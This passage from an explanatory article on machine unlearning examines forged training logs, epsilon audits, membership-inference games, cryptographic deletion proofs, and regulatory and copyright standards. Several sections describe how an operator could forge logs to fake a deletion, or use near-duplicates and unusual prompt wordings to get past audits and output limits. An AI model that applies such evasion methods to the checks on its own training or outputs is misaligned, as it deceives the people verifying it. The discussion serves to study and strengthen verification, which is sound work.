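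One test of forging used LeNet-5, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The forger drew random batches without the deleted image and kept the one whose update came closest to the logged checkpoint. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged steps missed the logged checkpoints by only about 10^-6.

Forging may not save any computation in this case. One pass through the 60,000 images takes 60 steps, and the deleted image appears in one of them. An operator who tries more than 60 batches to replace that step does more work than retraining would take, and so would forge only to keep the old model. A pass through a much larger dataset takes many more steps, so forging could also save work there.

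Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only at the level of the algorithm, and that the only claim an operator can have audited is that it used a particular algorithm open to outside scrutiny. They also say that forging invalidates approximate unlearning, because an operator could leave the model unchanged and still meet the definition. That is a fair objection to Cao and Yang's condition, which requires only that some retraining run could have produced the model, but a certificate compares how probable the model is under unlearning and under retraining.

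Thudi and colleagues add that an operator could choose batches to make the probabilities match too, but this would be a different training procedure from the certified one. They accept that certified methods give rigorous guarantees, provided somebody verifies that the operator ran the certified algorithm. Alkhatib and colleagues go further and treat forging as a reason to abandon indistinguishability as a goal. But a forged log is a false record of what an operator did, and the guarantee still holds for an operator who ran the procedure.

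### How practical forging is

A forged step is convincing only if its error is as small as the error from honestly recomputing a step. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured both. For the digit network with batches of 1,000, repeating a step on the same graphics card gave differences of about 10^-8, and repeating it on a different type of card gave about 10^-7. The forged steps of Thudi and colleagues had larger errors than either, so they would be detectable.

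At ordinary precision, when the forger had to replace every record in a batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times as large as the largest honest ones. Forging came closest to working when the forger replaced one record in a batch of 100 and the training used bfloat16, a less precise number format. The errors were then about as large as honest ones, or ten times larger.

The forger's success also varied during training. A record that the model already handles well barely affects the weights, so it is easy to replace. Most records affect the weights strongly early in training, and the forger has to replace the record then too, because it appears in every pass through the data.

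Setting the threshold is difficult for the verifier. A verifier who sees errors of 10^-8 on their own card might set the threshold there, then reject an honest operator whose different card produces errors of up to 10^-6. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other set of records could have produced a given step, and they held at every checkpoint sampled. According to Suliman and colleagues, that paper's threshold would be zero. A verifier can use a threshold of zero if they have the original hardware, software and random seeds, but often they won't.

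Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that records that can imitate a given update are rare. If each record consists of d numbers and the verifier tolerates an error of t, their general upper limit on the volume of such records is proportional to t^((d−r)/2), where r depends on the model. For linear regression, r is 2, so with ten numbers per record, dividing t by ten makes the limit 10,000 times smaller.

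They infer that a forger would need strange records, which a verifier could spot with statistical tests. This is less reassuring when the dataset contains a near-duplicate of the deleted record, which can produce almost the same update without looking strange.

An accurate log can also be misleading if the first checkpoint had already been trained on the record. Suliman and colleagues note that a log is valid evidence only if training started from random weights.

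### Estimating epsilon from repeated deletions

An auditor who can run the whole procedure many times can test the certificate itself. The definition limits a test's true-positive rate to e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus delta. Suppose a test labels 40% of unlearned models and 5% of retrained models as unlearned. If delta is negligible, e^ε must be at least 8, so epsilon is at least about 2.1 and a certificate with an epsilon of 0.5 is false.

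The number of runs limits what the auditor can prove. If the test makes no mistakes on 1,000 models of each kind, its true false-positive rate could still be about 0.3%, so the auditor can only show that epsilon is at least about 5.8.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues prove larger values with fewer runs by guessing about many records at once. They set aside a pool of records and, in each run, add a random half to the training data, train a model, and then unlearn that half. The auditor examines the result and guesses which records the procedure deleted and which it never used, a test on which random guessing would get half the records right on average.

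The retain set is the same in every run, so a certified method should produce nearly the same distribution of models each time. The more often the auditor guesses correctly, the larger epsilon must be. This gives a lower bound on epsilon with 95% confidence, without retraining a model.

The table shows the results for a small network trained on CIFAR-100, with the pool drawn at random.

| Method | Is there a proof? | Lower bound on epsilon |
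|---|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning (Koloskova and colleagues) | Yes | About 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set | No | 81.5 |
| Training to do worse on the forget set, then fine-tuning | No | 79.5 |
| A Newton-style step plus noise | Only for convex losses | 142.5 |

The proof behind the last method's certificate doesn't apply to this network, because the network's loss isn't convex. After unlearning, the model labelled 67% of the deleted photographs correctly, compared with 51% of new ones. Retrained models should do about equally well on both. The audit is most useful in cases like this, where an operator relies on a theorem without meeting its assumptions.

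A low score is much weaker evidence. Training to do worse on the forget set scored only 0.17 on a model of Shakespeare's plays, although the same approach did very badly on photographs. Noisy fine-tuning scored about 0 even when its noise was set for an epsilon of 100,000, which guarantees nothing. Either the method removes far more than its proof can show, or the auditor's guesses were not good enough to find what remained. In two tests with simple convex losses, the audit gave lower bounds of 1.45 and 0.29 for methods certified at an epsilon of 5, so it can miss much of the gap that a certificate allows.

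A passed audit rules out only failures that the auditor's attack would have detected. It can also miss rare failures. If a procedure leaves the data in place once in 1,000 deletions, an audit with 100 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it. The main version of the audit also assumes a delta of 0, so a high score doesn't strictly disprove a certificate that allows a larger delta. A very high average over a few runs is still strong evidence against the certificate, because rare events are unlikely to explain it.

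The auditor needs much more access than most outsiders have. For the noisy fine-tuning test, Sarmasarkar and colleagues divided the pool into six batches, which gives 20 ways to choose three. With 50 practice runs for each choice and 100 test runs, one setting takes about 1,100 rounds of training and unlearning. That many rounds are impractical for a model that a company can afford to train only once. The test also doesn't show that the company used the audited software for a real request.

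### A score that is always zero for retraining

Many researchers evaluate unlearning with a membership inference attack, which guesses whether a record was in the training data. They treat a lower success rate as better unlearning. *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) points out that full retraining doesn't always get the best score on this measure, even though it removes the data perfectly.

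An attack can guess correctly even against a retrained model, because attacks have biases. Suppose an attack always guesses that an ordinary photograph of a cat was in the original training data and that an odd photograph of a bird was not. If the cat photograph is in the forget set and the bird photograph is new, both guesses are right, even though the retrained model used neither photograph.

Tu and colleagues correct for this with a game. They divide the data at random into a retain set, a forget set and an equally large test set that the model never uses. The attacker receives the unlearned model and records from either the forget set or the test set, and has to say which set the records came from. The score is the difference between how often the attacker answers "forget set" when given forget-set records and when given test-set records, averaged over all possible divisions.

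For every division with the cat in the forget set and the bird in the test set, there is another with the two swapped. Retraining uses only the retain set, so it gives the same distribution of models in both. The biased attack is completely right in one and completely wrong in the other, so its average score is zero. The scores of any attack on a retrained model cancel in the same way.

A certificate limits the score for every attacker. The full definition of the score uses the best possible attacker, but researchers can try only a few, so the measured score has the same weakness as an audit. Researchers also can't run every possible division, so Tu and colleagues propose a test that compares swapped divisions and needs less computation.

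### Slightly altered copies of deleted records

A test that uses only the deleted records can miss knowledge about very similar ones. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) slightly altered deleted photographs and looked for cases where an unlearned model still labelled the altered version correctly but a retrained model didn't. They call this "residual knowledge". On CIFAR-10, they found it for more than 7% of the deleted photographs, using changes too small for a person to notice.

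This doesn't contradict a certificate. Hsu and colleagues say that guarantees don't readily extend to altered inputs, but they also acknowledge that indistinguishability still holds after any further processing of the model. Searching for altered photographs is one kind of processing, so a strict certificate also limits how much more often unlearned models can recognize them than retrained models do.

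According to one theory, a single unlearned model and a single retrained model can't disagree if epsilon and delta are both 0. But even two honestly retrained models can disagree about an altered photograph.

Hsu and colleagues also call some disagreement "inevitable", but the probability they prove for it can be very small. At an epsilon of 0.5 and a delta of 0.00001, that probability is at most about one in 20,000. The proof assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs.

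The experiment exposes a weakness in tests that query only the deleted records. An operator could train a model to get those photographs wrong while it still recognizes slightly altered versions of them. Hsu and colleagues propose extra training that penalizes a model for recognizing the altered versions. This could go too far, because a retrained model would still recognize many of them.

### Proving which computation the operator ran

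Cryptography can let a verifier check the operator's claim without trusting the operator's log. The operator publishes a commitment, a digital fingerprint that ties it to specific data and a specific model without revealing either. It can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the committed model came from running a stated procedure on the committed data.

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) presents such a system for deletion. The operator proves that the original training was genuine, that the deletion procedure ran correctly, and that the deleted record is absent from the new dataset. The proofs continue through later updates, so the operator can't quietly put the record back. The system doesn't stop an operator from adding the same content again under a new identifier, because an honest user might happen to have the same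 data.

Eisenhofer and colleagues tested the system on linear models and simple neural networks, using three deletion methods. One method subtracts the weight changes that a record directly caused but leaves the record's indirect effects on later training steps. The cryptographic proof shows that the operator ran this method correctly, but showing that the method removes the record's influence requires a separate mathematical proof.

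Cryptographic proofs don't automatically prevent forging either. An operator could choose batches that imitate the deleted record's effect and then honestly prove every step. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by selecting the batches with random numbers that the verifier can check. With 1,024 records, an operator who can freely pick batches of ten has about 3 × 10^23 to choose from. With the checked random numbers, each pass through the data uses only about 103 batches, and the operator can't choose their contents. A certificate that relies on noise needs similar protection, because an operator who could choose the noise could cancel its effect.

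The proofs require a lot of computation. For a network with four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs, Wang and colleagues needed 0.94 seconds to prove one training step on 50 records. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so 10,000 steps would take about 2.6 hours, even for this tiny network. In a sharded system, the operator only has to prove the retraining of the affected shard. The proof is 192 bytes long, and verifying it takes only 0.2 seconds however many steps it covers.

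Checking the random numbers doesn't help with near-duplicates, because these can enter the batches legitimately. Wang and colleagues propose flagging retained records whose updates closely resemble the deleted record's. They suggest that the operator could delete the flagged records too, but recognize that these may belong to other people and that someone could abuse the rule to remove legitimate data. Certified unlearning doesn't require deleting near-duplicates, since they belong to the retain set.

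All these checks concern which data and computations produced a model, and none of them measures which facts the model can reproduce. In the earlier example of the town's bridge, the company could retrain the affected shard, publish a valid proof of every step and score zero in Tu and colleagues' game, and its system would still give 1932 as the year the bridge opened.

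## Is the retrained model the right standard for privacy, copyright and dangerous capabilities?

Some people ask for deletion because they object to a company having used their data at all, and others because they object to what the model can produce. Matching a retrained model addresses the objection to use, but it addresses the objection to outputs only if the retrained model wouldn't produce the unwanted material either.

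### What a right to erasure covers

The retrained model is a reasonable standard for erasure requests under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because the law decides which data a company must delete and which it may keep. The right to erasure may cover one source of a fact but not another. Suppose a company trains a language model on Marta's forum post about her illness and on a newspaper article that also reports it. Marta then withdraws her consent for the post, and the company has no other legal basis for using it. The company may be able to keep the article, because Article 17 makes an exception for processing necessary for freedom of expression. In that case, a model retrained without the post could still name her illness, and Marta would have received what the law entitles her to.

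The company still has to choose the correct forget set. Marta's right covers personal data about her in texts that other people wrote, but few companies organize their training data by person. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's photographs should cover family pictures, or pictures with the person in the background. A certificate can't settle this, because its proof takes the forget set as given.

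### What European regulators ask of a trained model

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, uses a test for whether a model is anonymous that depends more on what people can get out of it. The Board explains in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never meant the model to reveal them. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of obtaining personal data about anyone whose data helped to train it, whether by extracting the data from the weights or by asking the model questions.

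A deletion certificate doesn't show that a model passes this test. Suppose a model retrained without Marta's post would name her illness 30% of the time, because of the newspaper article. With an epsilon of 0.5 and a delta of 0.00001, the certified model would name it between about 18% and 49% of the time. If the post was the only source, a retrained model could only guess, and the certified model could do hardly better. But the Board's test covers everyone in the training data, and Marta's certificate doesn't protect the people whose records remain. Differential privacy fits the test better because it limits what a model reveals about each record. The Board names it among the techniques authorities should look for.

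The Board doesn't treat a model's history as decisive either. If a company trains a model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous, the Board considers that the GDPR no longer applies to running the model. If the model isn't anonymous, an authority that finds a violation can order the company to erase part of the dataset, or in serious cases the whole dataset or the model. Before doing so, the authority may consider whether the company could fix the violation by retraining, and whether retraining is technically and financially feasible.

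In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which was open for public comment until 30 October. The draft's summary recommends deleting or anonymizing personal data as soon as possible, making it easier for people to exercise their rights, and limiting how much a model memorizes and repeats. The National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) describes the draft as unusually candid in acknowledging that developers can't easily make a model unlearn what it has learned. The Board also adopted guidelines on anonymization at the same meeting, according to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

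France's data protection authority, the CNIL, writes in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* that erasing data from a training set resembles erasing them from any large dataset, but erasing them from a model raises new difficulties. It says companies may take disproportionate complexity and cost into account. In *AI and GDPR*, it adds that cost or technical impossibility can sometimes justify refusing a request.

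When a company must act, the CNIL, a French regulator, accepts periodic retraining that covers many requests at once, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*. If retraining would be disproportionate, the company must use robust output filters or similar measures. The CNIL may therefore accept suppression from a company that can't reasonably retrain, even though the deleted data still influence the weights.

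As a precedent for suppressing information, Bogen and colleagues point to a 2019 case in which the EU's highest court required Google to remove certain links from its search results in EU countries, without necessarily deleting the underlying information. Suppression helps someone who fears exposure, but not someone who objects that a company trained on their data without consent, because the company still uses a model that learned from those data.

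Article 17 also requires a company that has made personal data public and must erase them to take reasonable steps to tell others who are processing the data about the erasure request. If a published model's weights contain personal data, the company could plausibly have to tell people who have downloaded the weights. That would help with saved copies of old models, which a certificate for the new model doesn't address.

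### Copyright

Copyright protects the way a work expresses something, but not the facts or ideas in it. Bogen and colleagues, discussing only US law, distinguish the copies a company makes during training from the copies a model produces. In the most similar earlier cases, courts accepted fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying, for intermediate copies made to generate new outputs. They are less likely to accept it for an output that is substantially similar to the original, unless the output parodies or comments on the original.

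Certified deletion therefore addresses what may be the weaker of a rights holder's two complaints. As in the Mickey Mouse example, a model may still produce a character after the studio's drawings are removed. Deletion can also remove too much. If a model learned a historical fact only from a deleted book, a certified model must lose that fact, even though copyright never protected it.

Companies might also use the retrained model as evidence in court. Suppose a studio sues an AI company over generated pictures of its cartoon fox. The company trains a model without the studio's drawings, shows that this model also produces the fox, and argues that the drawings can't have caused the output. This could matter because US law allows a defence of independent creation, which covers someone who makes a similar work without copying.

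Bogen and colleagues consider this argument tempting but wrong. It would be very hard for the company to ensure that the second model hadn't trained on any copies of the fox. The data might include photographs of toys of the fox or drawings by fans, and a model that learned the fox from those pictures did not invent it independently. Some of those pictures may be lawful, but the model can still learn the studio's design from them and reproduce it.

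They also doubt the reverse argument, in which the studio shows that the fox disappears when the company retrains without the studio's drawings. Because training is random, two models trained on the same data can produce quite different pictures. More training runs could help the studio. If 18 of 20 models trained with the drawings produced the fox and only 2 of 20 trained without them did, chance would be an unlikely explanation. More runs wouldn't help the company's argument, because all its retrained models might have learned from the same fan drawings.

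If the studio mainly wants to stop the outputs, a filter is the more direct remedy, but nobody can write a program that reliably recognizes "substantial similarity". Courts judge it case by case, and a colour scheme copied from one work may matter when the same scheme copied from another does not. Even if the company removes the fox completely from the model, the system around it must keep some information about what the fox looks like to block it.

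### Why removing the documents may leave the capability

A developer who wants to prevent a model from helping to make a weapon has little reason to care which documents the knowledge came from. Suppose the developer lists 400 papers on making a certain toxic molecule, removes their influence with a valid certificate, and announces that the model can no longer help with the task. The announcement doesn't follow from the certificate. It needs two more premises:

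1. The developer has certifiably removed the documents on the list.
2. The list was complete, so no other document in the training data teaches the task.
3. The remaining data do not suffice for the model to work the task out.

The certificate proves only the first statement. The second fails if a student's thesis or a forum post explains the same method in different words. The third can fail even if the list was complete, since ordinary chemistry lessons may contain enough to derive the answer. The third statement also becomes harder to defend as models get better at reasoning.

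If either premise fails, a certificate requires the model to keep some of the dangerous capability. Suppose a retrained model would answer a key question about the molecule correctly 60% of the time. With an epsilon of 0.5 and a delta of 0.00001, the certified model must answer it correctly at least 36% of the time. Training the model to refuse the question would make it safer, but the certificate would no longer be true.

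The retraining standard also has a problem when researchers work with a model that someone else trained. Triantafillou and colleagues note that these researchers may not know what was in the training data, and that the examples in their forget set may never have been there. If they weren't, the model retrained without those examples is the same as the original, and a procedure that changes nothing would qualify for a perfect certificate.

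Even if all three statements are true, they concern only the model. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who already has a recipe for a dangerous molecule and asks a model to explain the parts they don't understand. The model might also supply one missing detail, such as a single chemical reaction, that is harmless by itself. Whether such an answer is dangerous depends on what the user already knows, which no method of deleting training data can control.

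The retrained model can still be a good standard if a developer shows by experiment that the two extra premises hold. The filtering experiments on virology and medicine suggest that this is possible for some specialized subjects, at least in fairly small models. Unlike a test of the model's answers, a certificate would then also cover anything that someone does with the released model afterwards. A user who fine-tuned the certified model would be hardly more likely to recover the knowledge than one who fine-tuned the retrained model in the same way.

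### Four views of what developers should aim for

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for matching a retrained model. Their best argument is that the term has a definite meaning only if there is a fixed reference to compare against. They illustrate the problem with two benchmarks. TOFU compares unlearned models with retrained ones, but several later papers used it without that comparison and only counted how often models failed to reproduce the answers. WMDP measures whether a model does worse on questions about biological, chemical and cyber threats. This is useful to know, but a model can do worse on those questions while the training data still influence it.

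Yoon and colleagues respond to the objection that nobody can afford to retrain a very large model. They argue that the expense of retraining doesn't make a cheaper goal equivalent to it. They say researchers who can't retrain should name the best available stand-in, such as a checkpoint from before the model saw the forget set, and explain how it differs from a retrained model. They would also accept qualified terms such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" if each had its own standard of evidence.

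Triantafillou and colleagues also want to separate the goals, but they call matching the retrained model "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour or concept.

This position is strongest when the developer has found only part of a problem, such as 100 of the 1,000 corrupted records that someone has planted in a training set. The two goals then need different tests. A membership inference attack on the 100 is a sensible check for their influence, but it can't show whether the model has lost the behaviour, because the other 900 may still produce it.

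The two groups disagree about whether the wider goal has an objective reference. Yoon and colleagues regard removing behaviours as a matter of policy, since somebody has to decide where the behaviour begins and ends. This is convincing for "dangerous chemistry", where experts could draw the line in many places, but much less so for the 1,000 corrupted records, which are a definite set even if the developer doesn't know which they are.

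Bogen and colleagues argue that removal and suppression can't replace each other. A filter doesn't satisfy a law that requires a company to remove data from training, and a company that removes the data may still need a filter for similar outputs. They suggest that judges and regulators should ask for reasonable efforts at both instead of perfect results. This is probably the most practical of the four positions for someone who has to write a rule. It is less useful to an engineer, because it doesn't say how much removal or suppression is enough. It also works poorly for models whose weights anyone can download, since the developer can't force other people to run a filter.

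Alkhatib and colleagues would stop using the retrained model as the standard. They would rather have a model that trained on your data but came with a guarantee not to reveal your private information than one that never trained on your data but might reveal it. Their case is strongest when exposure is the only harm, because a person can understand a promise like "at most 1% of answers reveal this" without imagining a model that nobody has trained.

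### How a guarantee on outputs would work

Alkhatib and colleagues propose what they call (α, β)-output control. An evaluator first chooses a grading function g, which scores each output against the truth, and a threshold λ. An output is "admissible", written a = 1, if its score is at least λ. Otherwise a = 0. The unlearned model must satisfy two conditions:

P_r(a = 1) ≥ 1 − α

P_f(a = 0) ≥ β

P_r is the probability of failure on inputs like those in the retain set, and P_f is the probability of failure on inputs like those in the forget set. Alpha is therefore the highest failure rate allowed on material the model should keep, and beta is the lowest failure rate required on material it should forget.

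Suppose the company wants its model to stop revealing Marta's illness. It scores an output 1 if the output answers the question correctly and 0 if not, and sets the threshold at 1. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.99, the model must answer at least 95% of ordinary questions correctly and fail to name the illness in at least 99% of answers to questions about it.

The company can check this with a sample. If it asks the model 1,000 randomly drawn questions about Marta's illness and four answers reveal the illness, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Five would be too many, because at a true rate of exactly 1%, five or fewer answers would reveal the illness in about 7% of samples, compared with about 3% for four or fewer.

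This approach has advantages over a certificate. The company can test the one model it is about to release, whereas a certificate describes a procedure that could have produced many models. The company also doesn't have to retrain anything, and it can use any method that works, including changing the weights, adding a filter or both.

The choice of alpha and beta matters a great deal because Alkhatib and colleagues require only that beta be at least as large as alpha. If both are 0.05, a model that fails on 5% of all questions meets the definition even if the company has done nothing to it.

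### Where a guarantee on outputs falls short

Someone has to choose the measure of harm in advance. Alkhatib and colleagues see this as a strength because it makes the company state which harm it is trying to prevent. But their definition works only for some measures. They suggest the grader could score outputs for toxicity or bias, with higher scores for more desirable outputs. With β = 0.99, the second condition would then require the model to give undesirable answers to at least 99% of the forget prompts. An upper limit on the rate of toxic answers, with a separate requirement for accuracy on everything else, would avoid this.

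The test questions also have to resemble the questions people will really ask. Suppose one unusual wording in every 200 always makes the model name Marta's illness, and the others never do. The average rate is 0.5%, which meets the 1% limit, but a user who discovers the wording can get the answer whenever they like and tell others how to do the same.

A user who doesn't know any special wording can keep asking. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of revealing the illness, someone who asks 500 times has a 99% chance of seeing it at least once, although they may not be able to tell which answer is right. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate probing can break the match between test questions and real ones, and point to statistical methods that allow for some change. These methods help if the questions drift moderately, but they are less reassuring against someone looking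 for the worst possible question. A certificate avoids this weakness because its limit holds for every way of questioning the released model, but it limits only how much more the user can learn from that model than from a retrained one.

A guarantee on outputs can also draw attention to the deletion. Alkhatib and colleagues point out that forget inputs are easy to recognize if the model gives the same fixed response to all of them. If the model discusses other people's public careers but refuses every question about Marta, users may guess that she asked for her data to be deleted.

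Finally, meeting the two conditions doesn't show that the company stopped using the data. A model could pass after training on Marta's post if it then learned to refuse questions about her illness. A model that never saw the post could also fail because it learned about the illness from the newspaper. Alkhatib and colleagues concede that meeting the conditions may not satisfy data protection law, which mainly concerns how companies process data. They suggest handling that requirement through separate work on what people can recover from a model's weights. But even if nobody could recover the post, the company might still have trained on it.

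| Guarantee | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Certified deletion of listed records | The model is hard to distinguish from one that never trained on these records | The model cannot produce what the records said |
| Certified deletion of every record of a behaviour | The model is hard to distinguish from one that never trained on any example of it | Nobody can bring the behaviour back by supplying information in a prompt |
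| (α, β)-output control | On inputs like those tested, the model fails at the stated rates | The company did not use the data, or a determined user cannot get the answer |
| A filter with no measured failure rate | The operator tries to block outputs that the filter recognizes | The data's influence is gone, or the filter catches most unwanted outputs |

A company can't always give both kinds of guarantee for the same model. If a retrained model would name Marta's illness 90% of the time because of the newspaper article, a certificate with an epsilon of 0.5 requires the unlearned model to name it at least 83.5% of the time, but output control with β = 0.99 allows the model to name it at most 1% of the time.

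The company could avoid this conflict by certifying the model and adding a separate filter. The filter leaves the weights unchanged, so the certificate remains true, and the company can test the outputs of the whole system. But a filter that looks for Marta's name and illness has to store the information she wanted the company to erase. This may be one reason the CNIL, as PPC Land reports, prefers general rules against producing personal data to a blacklist of people who have exercised their rights. A rule against revealing any private person's medical history would cover Marta without keeping a record of her.
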